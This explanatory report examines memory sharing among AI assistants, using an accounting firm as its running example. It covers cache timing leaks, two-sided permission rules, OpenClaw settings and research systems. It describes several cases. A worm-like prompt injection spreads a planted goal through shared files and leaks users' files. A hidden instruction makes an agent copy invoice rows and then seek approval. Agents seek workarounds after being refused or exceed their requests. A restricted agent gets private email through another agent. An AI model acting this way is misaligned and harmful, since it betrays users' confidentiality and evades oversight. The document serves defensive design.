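The researchers simulated 36 such workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 people. At the start of a run, one assistant's user had a file that contained an attacker's goal and instructions for spreading it. The goals ranged from a preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. An assistant that adopted the goal directly from this file counted as the first hop. If it then wrote a file that passed the goal to another assistant, the attack had reached a second hop. The researchers ran each simulation twice per model,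 using OpenClaw for every assistant:

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The researchers also estimated the probability p that a chain continues from one hop to the next. If S(h) is the share of runs that reach hop h, then

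S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹

For Luna, S(1) was 0.80 and p was 0.71, which gives about 29% at the fourth hop. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, S(1) was 1.00 and p was 0.98, which gives about 94%. The observed rates are lower mainly because many simulations ended while the attack was still spreading, and p corrects for this.

In three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three infected files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on Luna and at least 77% of those running on the other models. The longest chains of infection had eight hops. One file in a DeepSeek run kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing an infected assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the goal again from the next infected file it read.

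These rates depend on conditions that favour the attacker. In the main experiments, the assistants could send their drafts to an outside service that the attacker controlled, and the service helped to keep the attack intact. Nearly all infected assistants sent drafts there, so their users' files leaked too. The test without the service covered only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In that test, the attack reached 21% of assistants, and it reached a second hop in 30% of runs.

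The people, files and patterns of sharing were artificial, and the researchers did not attack the strongest models. They developed a separate attack for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, with the attack making a second hop in about a fifth of runs. Better models seem to make such an attack more expensive, but the study does not show whether they make it impractical. Plainly harmful goals spread less than the mixture of goals in the table, reaching 27% of assistants with Luna but 91% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

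Reading an infected file was usually enough for an assistant to adopt the goal. This happened in 69% of cases with Luna and in every case with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. What limited the spread was how often a clean assistant came across such a file. That favours defences that act on files and memory before an assistant uses them:

- A classifier can check whether an instruction that is about to enter memory really came from the user. One caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.
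- A list of approved outside addresses, or a request for the user's consent before sending files to a new one, can cut off the attacker's service.
- Screening the most widely shared files first can save effort, since a fifth of the infected assistants in the larger simulations caused 69% of the transmissions.

The attack used to test the classifier wasn't designed to evade it, so the classifier might do worse against an attacker who tries to. OpenClaw applies none of these checks by default.

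In the accounting firm, a stranger's document could reach Ana's assistant as an attachment to a request for a quote. If the assistant copied part of it into the firm's proposal template, Ben's assistant would read that part the next time Ben prepared a proposal, even though nobody had opened anyone else's memory.

### What a fast reply can reveal

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each piece of text, which many providers store in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses these results and the reply starts sooner. If several customers share the cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

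In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. For each test, they collected 250 reply times for prompts that began with text a first user had just sent, and 250 for random prompts. Without a cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution, so a clear difference reveals caching. They then repeated the test with two users in the same organisation, where the provider supported organisations, and with two unconnected users.

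"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but its shared cache was for an embedding model. The caches for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models were shared only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

Gu and colleagues found a real but narrow leak, and could not reconstruct other people's prompts in practice. An attacker has to guess the text exactly, and each guess enters the cache, which spoils a second measurement. Detection also fell to chance as the matching passage got shorter. A long standard form with one blank would be an easier target than a short note about Orchard's bid.

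After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that organisations never share caches, even if their prompts are identical. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* states that each project has a separate cache for Claude models on Google Cloud.

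Ana's assistant and Ben's can still share a cache that is separated only by organisation if the firm uses one account for both. Gu and colleagues suggest creating separate organisations for groups of staff who should not learn each other's business. According to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a set of third-party course notes, Anthropic's own interface now separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. The firm should confirm this with the provider before relying on it. The website agent is less of a worry because its own instructions come before a visitor's words, so its prompts would rarely begin the same way as those from Ana's assistant.

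Giving each user a separate cache closes this leak completely, and Gu and colleagues expect it to keep most of the savings, since different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. Turning caching off would cost much more. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code developer who says prompt caching makes long-running agents feasible.

A cache can affect more than timing. Lin and colleagues describe a system that made different decisions when it reused stored results than when it processed the same visible text from scratch, because the stored results carried traces of the context that produced them. Such a cache could affect one agent's work as well as reveal something about another's. The exact reuse that Gu and colleagues describe should not have this effect.

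### Closing and narrowing the channels

Steven Lipner published a reply to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it down unreasonably.

Lampson's conclusion about storage still holds for agents. Access rules can close the routes through private notes, transcripts, temporary files and backups, and separate caches close the timing leak between users. Finding every store is harder, as he warned. The same rules can cover some shared files. If the assistants can read the proposal template but only a person can change it, Ana's assistant cannot use the template to pass information to Ben's unless that person lets the information through.

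An agent's legitimate channels can carry much more information than the bill in Lampson's example. A fixed format can limit a bill to a few bits, but an agent's emails and reports are free text that can hold a client's whole file. Where a tool needs only a few set fields, the firm can restrict its inputs almost as tightly as a bill. For everything else, the firm has to check what leaves the agent and who will receive it. Files that agents must both read and write need checks on reads as well as writes, because they can carry instructions into an agent as well as secrets out of it.

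Other channels can only be narrowed. Suppose Ben can see which of 16 half-hour slots Ana's assistant books in the office calendar. Each booking can convey at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If Orchard's bid could be any of 100 round figures, identifying it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so two bookings would be enough if the assistant and Ben had agreed on a code. Without a code, Ben would learn little more than when Ana is busy. The firm could hide the booking details or limit the number of bookings. Lampson likewise suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity when closing it is impractical.

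The model provider and the firm's staff, by contrast, receive the information openly. The firm could remove the outside provider by running a model on its own hardware. But a partner who has read both clients' files will still know Orchard's bid when she advises Pine, and the firm can prevent that only by giving the two accounts different supervisors.

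## Permission to share, given on both sides

The accounting firm still has notes that its assistants should share, such as the two tips about the filing portal. Opt-in sharing lets them do this without a common pool. The software blocks every attempt to read another agent's notes until someone authorized to do so turns sharing on.

Under this default, nothing is shared without explicit permission. An agent that the firm adds next month cannot read anyone's existing notes, and a note that nobody has labelled stays private. AWS likewise denies any request to its cloud services that no policy allows, and an explicit prohibition overrides a permission. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, also starts from private memory. It allows sharing through a list of named readers, a workspace for one task, or an export that a person approves, and it never automatically shares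 records labelled highly sensitive.

The software has to apply the decision before it fills the model's context window. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, tested the small model Qwen3-8B with varying amounts of information about the person asking. Even when the model was given the person's name and how close they were to the owner, it disclosed at least 94% of the items that the person was not allowed to see. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes leaving forbidden records out of the context instead of editing them or checking the model's answer.

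### The two-sided rule

Two-sided permission requires agreement from the owner of a record and from its reader. If m is a record that belongs to agent A, then

B reads m ⇒ B ∈ scope(m) and A ∈ sources(B)

Here scope(m) is the set of agents that A's configuration allows to see the record, and sources(B) is the set of agents whose notes B's configuration accepts. The firm should keep both settings where no agent can edit them. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in an email could cause an assistant to share its own notes with other agents.

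For Ana's tip about attachments, there are four combinations:

| Ana's assistant's configuration | Ben's assistant's configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grants access | Accepts Ana's assistant | Ben's assistant can read the tip |
| Grants access | Does not accept it | Refused |
| Does not grant access | Accepts Ana's assistant | Refused |
| Does not grant access | Does not accept it | Refused, as at the start |

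The table covers only one direction. Ana's assistant can read Ben's tip only after his assistant's configuration grants access and hers accepts it.

### What each permission protects

The owner's grant protects confidentiality. Ben's assistant might accept notes from every agent in the firm, but it would still not receive Orchard's bid, because Ana's assistant has not granted access.

Requiring the reader to accept a source protects the integrity of what it reads. The website agent could offer everyone its notes, which include the visitor's claim about a new bank account. If an offer were enough, any agent could get its text read by any other. Ana's assistant does not accept the website agent as a source, so the claim never reaches her invoices. Accepting a source does not make it reliable, though. If someone plants a false record among Ben's notes about the filing portal, Ana's assistant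 can still read it once it has accepted Ben's assistant as a source.

Requiring both permissions also makes accidental sharing less likely. If careless editing wrongly opens each side 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, both sides will be wrongly open 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time.

One drawback is that Ana may believe she has shared her tip when nobody has set Ben's assistant to accept it. The software should therefore show her that the grant is still pending.

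### Cross-account access at AWS

When a user in one AWS account requests something stored in another, AWS checks the policies of both accounts and allows the request only if both checks succeed, according to its *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. Huawei Cloud documents the same rule.

AWS gives the example of Carlos, a developer who tries to save a file in another account's storage area for production logs. AWS refuses because the policy on his role forbids access to anything with "log" in its name, and the storage area has no policy granting him access. He then tries the production area he should have used, and the request succeeds because his role's policy allows it and the area's policy lets his role write files. His own policy would also let him delete files there, but the owner's policy does not, and he can do only what both policies allow.

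The comparison with agents has two limits. First, the requester's policy at AWS only controls which resources an account's users may access. An agent deciding whether to accept a note must also judge whether it is reliable, because the note can change how the agent behaves. Second, AWS requires both permissions only for access between accounts. Within one account, either the user's policy or the resource's policy is enough for most resources, so a firm that ran all its agents in one account would usually have to add the second check itself.

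### OpenClaw's sharing switches

OpenClaw's default for access between agents has moved from narrow to broad. An advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists overly broad access to session transcripts as a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.14, but with little practical risk for a single agent or a trusted group. The fix limited agents by default to their current session and any sessions started from it.

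A later version introduced the present default, which lets agents with the right tools read one another's sessions and send messages to them. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, the change applies wherever an operator has left two settings blank. Explicit restrictions still apply. An operator who had relied on the old default to block this access could therefore allow it by upgrading.

Operators can turn this access off or limit it with a list of agents. OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains that both the agent making a request and the agent it is trying to reach must be on the list. This does not amount to permission from both sides, because there is only one central list and it does not specify whose notes each agent may read. Any two agents on the list can reach each other. If the firm listed all three of its agents so that the website agent could message both accountants' assistants,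 Ana's and Ben's assistants could also read each other's sessions unless other restrictions prevented it.

An empty list lets all agents reach one another. Deleting an agent removes it from the list, so if the firm had listed only two temporary agents and later deleted both, all the remaining agents could reach one another. OpenClaw tells operators to check the list after every deletion and provides a security audit that finds agents with unrestricted access. OpenClaw is stricter about helper sessions. By default, an agent can start them only under its own identity, and the operator has to list any other agents it may use.

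An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* describes how an operator could configure an individual agent to search other agents' transcripts. OpenClaw removed this option in version 2026.8.1. Each agent's built-in memory search now covers only its own memory and sessions, although the separate transcript search can still reach other agents' transcripts.

To share notes, an operator puts them in a folder and adds that folder to the search settings of each agent that should read them. Only the reader's side has a setting. The owner agrees, in effect, by putting a note in the folder, and does not choose which agents may read it. The setting accepts any file path, so an operator could give Ben's assistant access to Ana's private folder with one edit, unless the computer's file permissions prevented it. Adding a folder to the defaults for all agents would also let the website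 agent search it.

### What a grant should specify

"Ben's assistant may read Ana's notes" leaves too much open. A grant for the tip about attachments could say:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Records | Notes that Ana has checked and tagged "filing portal" |
| Operation | Read, but not edit or delete |
| Purpose | Preparing and filing tax returns |
| Duration | Until 31 January |
| Passing on | Only to other accountants' assistants in the firm |

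The grant should also state whether it covers future records. For example, OpenClaw's *Connect and choose a provider* describes a public link that shows a conversation's future text as well as its existing text. Someone who checked the conversation before sharing it could expose a secret by adding it the next day. In the firm's case, a new note should stay private until Ana has checked and tagged it.

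Software can easily enforce a grant's limits on records, operation and duration. Purpose is harder to enforce, because the store can check which note an agent requests but not what the model will do with it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. The firm can get closer to enforcing a purpose by tying the grant to a task, so that Ben's assistant can read the tip while preparing a return but not while writing to Pine. OpenClaw's *Security and Privacy* describes a similar approach to approvals, which apply only to the exact request, command, session and person that received them. If the circumstances change, the software stops or asks for approval again.

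### How separate grants add up

Permission to pass information on needs to be decided separately from permission to read it, because several reasonable grants can combine into a disclosure that nobody approved. The firm might add a fourth agent to plan staff time. Ana's assistant lets the planning agent read her workload notes, and the planning agent writes in its own notes on availability, "Ana is busy with Orchard's hospital bid until 16 May." The planning agent lets the website agent read those notes so that visitors can book appointments. When a visitor from Pine asks why Ana has nothing free before 16 May, the website agent tells them about Orchard's bid. Both grants satisfy the two-sided rule, but Ana never allowed the website agent to read anything about Orchard.

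Such chains can spread a record quickly. If each of 20 agents shares its notes with two others and copies what it reads into its own notes, one record could reach 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 other agents in three steps and all 19 in four.

In *Agent-to-Agent Communications*, an operator running ten agents in one OpenClaw gateway reports that a restricted agent obtained the owner's private email by asking a more powerful agent to fetch it. The operator responded by limiting the commands and tools available to each restricted agent.

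#### Keeping restrictions on copies

One remedy is to apply the strict rule for summaries to every derived record, so that only agents entitled to all its sources may read it. If the software makes record m′ from m₁ to mₖ, then

scope(m′) ⊆ scope(m₁) ∩ … ∩ scope(mₖ)

Only the planning agent may read Ana's workload notes, so the website agent could not read a note derived from them. A person could then release a shorter version saying that Ana is free from 17 May.

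To apply this rule, the software must track which sources went into a record. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that does this. It treats a new file as possibly containing something from every source the agent used, even if the agent copied nothing. It then classifies each proposed action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions. When the software used it to block forbidden and unknown actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

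The cautious assumption can also block useful work. *AgentKernel* warns that if one secret note makes a whole session secret, most of the agent's memory becomes unusable, so it attaches restrictions to individual records instead.

#### Can a person spot the chain?

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people would notice. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless.

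Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Approved forbidden requests | Approved legitimate requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
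| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly seems to have helped, though reviewers also took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered approval of forbidden requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the two groups each approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, so the firm should not rely on Ana to notice when a harmless-looking grant completes a violation.

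### Hard cases

#### The note concerns someone who never agreed

Ana's assistant may have stored this note: "Orchard's finance director is on sick leave until June. Send questions to her deputy." Before going on holiday, Ana wants to share it with the assistant of the colleague covering for her. Both configurations can allow this, even though the director hasn't agreed to having her information stored or shared.

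*Who Remembers What?* (2026) argues that a shared memory in real use would need to get users' consent before sharing their experience and let them inspect and delete what it had learned from them. That would not help the director, who does not use the firm's system. Asking everyone mentioned in a note for consent would be impractical, since even an invoice names several people. It would be better here to share only what the colleague needs to know, which is that questions should go to the deputy.

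The same problem is more serious with a client's secrets. Ana cannot give Ben's assistant a right to Orchard's bid that she does not have herself. The two-sided rule checks only that both configurations agree, so the choice of who may approve a grant is very important.

#### One administrator edits both configurations

In a small firm, the same person will probably manage every agent. The rule still prevents sharing if she changes one setting by accident, but it offers little protection if she misunderstands a request and changes both, or uses a template that makes every agent grant and accept everything. Mistakes on the two sides are then not independent, so the chance that both are wrongly open could be close to 2% instead of 0.04%.

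The firm gets the full benefit only if a different person confirms each side. Ana could approve grants of Orchard's notes, and Ben could decide which sources his assistant accepts. The administrator would only enter their decisions.

#### An agent asks for access in the middle of a task

While preparing a tax return, Ana's assistant might ask to read all of Ben's notes because one of them may explain an error on the portal. Ana wants to finish the return, so she has a reason to agree quickly. The request could also come from an instruction hidden in something the assistant has read.

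Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people often postpone the decision even when they set standing rules. The study had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

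When the agent then asked, people usually said yes. About 60% of the excessive actions in this group went ahead, 148 in total, and people had approved 133 of them during the day. The group's rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action separately. The designs differed in several ways, so the result does not show that standing rules are inherently worse. It does suggest that a rule requiring the agent to ask leaves the hard decision until people are most eager to continue with their work.

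The firm could set the assistant to carry on without Ben's notes and record the request for someone to consider later. If the matter is urgent, Ben could release the relevant note for that task only. The store itself has to enforce a refusal, because *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for other ways to reach their goal after someone denies a request.

#### Access ends after the content was copied

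Revoking permission stops future reads, but copies may survive in the reader's notes, transcripts, summaries or emails. Copies of a tip about the filing portal do little harm, but copies of Orchard's bid could do a lot.

On shared installations where operators have assigned roles, OpenClaw checks access again after loading a transcript and doesn't disclose it if access has been revoked since the first check. It also checks again just before starting a software update requested through a chat channel, but it cannot cancel an update that has already begun.

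Under *GateMem*'s standard for deletion, an agent should not later recover, confirm or indirectly reconstruct what a user asked it to forget. Meeting that standard after a grant ends would mean finding every copy of the shared notes and everything derived from them. The firm can make this easier by recording which notes came from which sources, and by having assistants look up shared notes each time they need them instead of saving copies. The firm cannot make Ben forget a figure he has already read, so a short grant covering few records is safer than a broad one that the firm plans to revoke.

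### Counting the permissions

With n agents, there are n(n − 1) possible one-way grants. The firm's three agents have six, which someone could review in a few minutes. Twenty agents have 20 × 19 = 380, and the two-sided rule requires an acceptance for each, making 760 settings. Most can be left off. But if all 20 agents should share tips about the filing portal, someone has to switch on all 760, and a 21st agent adds another 40 grants and 40 acceptances.

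People who get many permission requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. Anthropic cites this figure to support a product change, and the figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports more direct evidence from a test in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

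Other studies had similar results. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. All this evidence concerns agents' actions, mostly in software work, rather than granting access to memory. But 760 similar-looking settings would probably tire an administrator in much the same way.

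A shared space with a list of members reduces the number of decisions because all members get access to the same records. Twenty agents need 20 entries, and a 21st needs one more. This suits the tips about the filing portal but not the notes about Orchard or Pine. Finer rules do not reduce the number of decisions by themselves, even in a system such as Collaborative Memory, which Lum and Zhang note represents access rights as graphs that include provenance.

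## Shared knowledge bases with defined membership

A shared knowledge base contains only what people deliberately add to it. If Ben's assistant has permission to search Ana's notes on the filing portal, the software has to separate those notes from the rest of her assistant's memory on every search. With a shared knowledge base, that separation happens once, when someone adds a note. Orchard's bid stays in the private memory of Ana's assistant, so a search of the shared knowledge base cannot return it, even if a filter is missing. Someone could still add the bid by mistake, but the firm can guard against that by controlling what gets added instead of having to filter every search.

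### From blackboards to membership lists

The idea of a common workspace dates back to at least 1962, when the computer scientist Allen Newell compared a problem-solving program to a group of workers looking at one blackboard. Each worker can read everything on it and adds to it when he has something to contribute.

In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system of this kind, Hearsay-II, to recognise speech. Separate programs handled sounds, syllables, words and phrases. When one program posted a guess about a syllable, another could use it to propose a word, and a program with rules of grammar could raise or lower that word's estimated likelihood. The programs did not need information about one another, because they communicated only through the board.

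A blackboard suits agents that work on one problem for one owner, when nothing needs to be hidden from any of them. The accounting firm's assistants share some knowledge but work on separate problems. A shared knowledge base therefore keeps the blackboard's shared space but adds a list of members and a check on what gets posted.

### How a note gets into the space

Suppose the portal rejects Orchard's tax return, and Ana's assistant stores this private note: "Orchard's return failed because the hospital tender papers made a 14 MB attachment. The portal's limit is 10 MB." The firm could turn it into a shared note in seven steps:

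1. Ana's assistant proposes a note for the space. The original stays in its private memory.
2. The assistant removes everything about the client.
3. Ana checks that the new text gives away no confidences, and a colleague checks that it is true.
4. The software adds a label with the author, the date and the sources.
5. The colleague publishes the note, and every member can now find it.
6. If the portal's limit changes, a member reports it and the colleague replaces the note.
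7. On a set date, the note expires unless someone confirms that it is still correct.

For the second step, it is safer to write a new sentence containing only the general fact than to just delete Orchard's name. The new sentence could be "The filing portal rejects attachments above 10 MB. Split them first." If only the name were deleted, Ben could still tell who was bidding from "A client bidding for a hospital contract had a 14 MB attachment rejected."

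The two checks in the third step need to be done by different people. Anyone can test the size limit with a trial upload, but only someone who knows Orchard's business can tell whether a sentence reveals any of it. Ben should not judge that, because he would have to read the proposal first. Ana therefore has to clear the text before anyone else sees it.

The label can also leak. The true source of the note is Orchard's tax return, and a label that names it would put back the detail that the assistant removed. The firm could show members a short label and keep the full record in a log that few people can open:

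| Field | What members see |
|---|---|
| Note | The filing portal rejects attachments above 10 MB. Split them first. |
| Proposed by | Ana's assistant |
| Checked | 12 January, by trial upload |
| Expires | 1 October |
| Source | In the restricted log |

Correction and expiry matter more in a shared knowledge base than in private memory, because a wrong note can mislead all the agents instead of just one. When someone replaces a note, the old version should stay in the log so that people can find any work that relied on it.

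If 20 agents each propose three notes a day and each note takes two minutes to check, someone will spend two hours a day checking notes, and will probably start to approve them without reading them. The firm could limit the number of proposals, or have a model reject the obviously unsuitable ones first. It could also restrict the shared space to a few subjects, such as the portal and tax deadlines, where a note about a client would stand out.

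### Separate rights to read and to write

The right to read determines who can learn from the space, and the right to write determines who can influence its members. Some agents should have only one of these, so the firm needs to set them separately:

| Member | Read | Propose notes | Publish, correct or remove notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's and Ben's assistants | Yes | Yes | No |
| The colleague who checks notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
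| Website agent | No | No | No |

The website agent does need some common information, such as the office's opening hours. The firm could keep that in another space, which the agent can read but not change. No visitor could then alter the hours by talking to the agent. For quote requests, the firm could let the agent add to an inbox that it cannot read, so that a visitor cannot trick it into revealing other people's requests.

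The right to add members needs as much care, because a new member normally sees everything already in the space, including notes that people approved for a smaller group. A note that is safe to share among five accountants may not be safe to share with a contractor who joins later. Whoever admits the contractor should review the existing notes first or give the contractor access only to new ones.

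### Collaborative Memory

*Collaborative Memory*, by Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture (2025), describes a detailed version of such a space for organisations in which many people use many agents. The system represents permissions as two graphs. One links each user to the agents they may call on, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as databases and tools. Administrators can add or remove links at any time.

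The system keeps a private memory store for each user and a shared store. When a user asks a question, a coordinating model divides it among suitable agents. After an agent answers, a language model turns the exchange into short "fragments", each with a topic and an explanation, and the system stores them without human approval. The model uses one prompt to produce fragments useful to that user for the private store, and another to produce fragments that would benefit anyone, without details specific to the user, for the shared store.

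#### The reading rule

Each fragment m carries a permanent record of when it arose, which user contributed it, which agents took part and which resources they used. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to fragment m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u can access at time t. R(m) is the set of resources used to produce the fragment, and R(a, t) is the set that the serving agent a is allowed to use at time t. The condition A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) means that the user must have access to every agent that contributed to the fragment, and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) means that the serving agent must have access to every resource used to produce it.

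Under this rule, the firm's three agents would share nothing. Only Ana can use her assistant, so nobody else can read a fragment to which it contributed. Suppose the firm adds a filing agent that both accountants may use. It can open the portal's manual but no client's ledger, while each accountant's assistant can open the manual and its own client's ledger. The rule then gives these results for three fragments in the shared store:

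| Fragment | Contributing agent | Resources | Ben, served by his assistant | Ana, served by the filing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The portal's limit is 10 MB | Filing agent | Manual | Can read | Can read |
| Orchard's unpaid invoices | Ana's assistant | Orchard's ledger | Cannot read | Cannot read |
| A remark by Ana about Orchard's bid | Filing agent | None | Can read | Can read |

Ana can see the unpaid invoices through her own assistant but not through the filing agent, because the filing agent is not authorized to access ledger data.

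Suppose Ben stops doing tax work, and the firm removes the link between him and the filing agent. That agent is no longer in A(Ben, t), so he loses access to the portal fragment at his next request. Nobody has to relabel the fragment or search for everything he could read. Ana's access does not change.

#### What the rule leaves to the rest of the system

The third fragment in the table shows a weakness in the printed rule. Ana mentioned the bid in conversation, so the fragment's set of resources is empty, and an empty set passes the resource test for every agent. Ben is allowed to use the filing agent, so the fragment passes the agent test too. The system records that Ana contributed the fragment, but the rule never checks the contributor. Read literally, the rule would also let Ben retrieve fragments from Ana's private store if they came from the filing agent.

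The working system avoids this by searching only the requesting user's private store and the shared one. Ana's privacy therefore depends on that division and on a language model leaving her remark out of the shared store. If the model writes to the shared store that hospital catering contracts go for about £4.2 million a year, Ben will be able to read it. The firm could add its own test to keep fragments about one client from anyone who works for a rival.

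Access also depends on how an agent labels what it writes after reading memory. Suppose Ben's assistant reads the portal fragment and answers a question without opening the manual. If the new fragment lists only Ben's assistant and no resources, Ben will still be able to read it after he loses his link to the filing agent. Rezazadeh and colleagues do not specify that a new fragment inherits the sources of the fragments it draws on, so the firm would have to add the strict rule for derived records.

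Finally, the rule checks whether a user may call on an agent that can see a resource, but not whether the user may see that resource. In the researchers' business test, the financial analyst may use a recommendation agent that can open all four resources, including the market and logistics data, although the researchers describe a strategy director as the only user with access to all agents and resources. An administrator who checks only the links between users and agents could easily miss the analyst's indirect access.

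#### Three experiments

All three experiments used GPT-4o. In the first, five simulated users queried six agents, each with its own collection of news articles on a subject such as sport or business. The questions came from MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions that require facts from several articles. The experiment compared shared memory with separate memories, varying the proportion of questions common to all five users from 0% to 75%.

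With shared memory, accuracy averaged above 0.90, slightly higher than with separate memories. Sharing had a clearer effect on searches and other calls to resources, which fell by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped and by up to 59% when three quarters did. In one case, a user asked who was on trial for cryptocurrency fraud, and the system stored an explanation of the charges against Sam Bankman-Fried, the former head of the exchange FTX. It reused that explanation when another user asked about FTX.

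The count of resource calls leaves out writing the fragments, which also requires a model. Users with separate memories also needed fewer calls over time, because they benefited from their own earlier questions. The accounting firm's saving would come mostly from questions about the portal.

In the second experiment, the business test, GPT-4o invented 200 projects, such as finding promising skincare markets in Europe, and simulated the databases and forecasting tools. A market researcher, a financial analyst, a logistics lead and the strategy director each had access to different agents. Sharing reduced the number of resource calls even though most users could see only part of the memory. The researchers did not measure the quality of the advice because there were no correct answers to compare it with.

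The third experiment changed permissions while the system was running. Five users asked 100 questions in total about five scientific subjects, with one specialist agent for each subject. The researchers repeated the same questions in nine blocks. They added links between users and agents until everyone could use every agent, and then removed most of them again. The system kept its memory throughout:

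| Block | Links, out of 25 | Accuracy | Resource calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Accuracy rose and fell with access, as expected. The last block had few calls partly because, by design, the system had already processed the same questions eight times.

Access to the right specialists does not fully explain the accuracy with five links. Each user asked four questions on each subject, so five links gave users the right specialist for only 20 of the 100 questions. Perfect answers to those 20 would produce an accuracy of 0.20, so some of the other answers must have earned credit, perhaps because GPT-4o could answer them without a specialist or because an agent covered a related subject. Memories from before the researchers removed a link could also have contributed. The published results do not include a separate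 score for questions whose specialist a user had lost, which would help to settle this.

Rezazadeh and colleagues report strict compliance with the access policies, though they warn that language models may occasionally breach a policy. Their record of which agents and resources each user reached shows no use without a link. They did not test whether the wording of shared fragments gave away what one user had told an agent, which is the main risk for Ana and Ben. None of their users tried to extract secrets or plant false fragments, and they changed only the links between users and agents, not those between agents and resources.

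### Two designs from September 2026

#### AIM

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design from Microsoft. A language model labels each memory private or public, so users do not have to. Only the owner can retrieve a private memory, while every user can retrieve a public one. The model's instructions list team meetings, deadlines, announcements and shared resources as signs of public information, and personal preferences, individual schedules, direct messages, and health or financial details as signs of private information.

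In one example from the test data, a customer's conversation produces a public memory that a winter storm is delaying deliveries in the north-eastern United States. When another customer asks why a parcel is late, the agent can find the explanation without learning anything about the first customer's order.

The database applies the labels before it ranks the results, so other people's private memories are never candidates. When AIM checks for duplicates, it compares a private memory only with the same user's private memories, which avoids the leak that can arise from checking across users. But these measures protect a memory only if its label is right, and even the best model in the tests mislabelled about 4% of memories. In the firm, a model could plausibly treat the closing date of the hospital tender as a team deadline and make Ana's note about it public.

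"Public" is also too broad for the firm, because visitors would have access to every public memory if the website agent used the same service. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as future work, limiting public memories to chosen groups of users, so the current design has no membership lists.

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of who may change a public memory. In the main account, only the memory's creator can update or delete it. But the published algorithm checks only whether the user can see the memory, and according to the limitations section, any user can add or edit false public information. If the algorithm is accurate, a visitor who announces a new bank account could replace the firm's real one for everybody.

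#### Kernel-Managed Shared Memory

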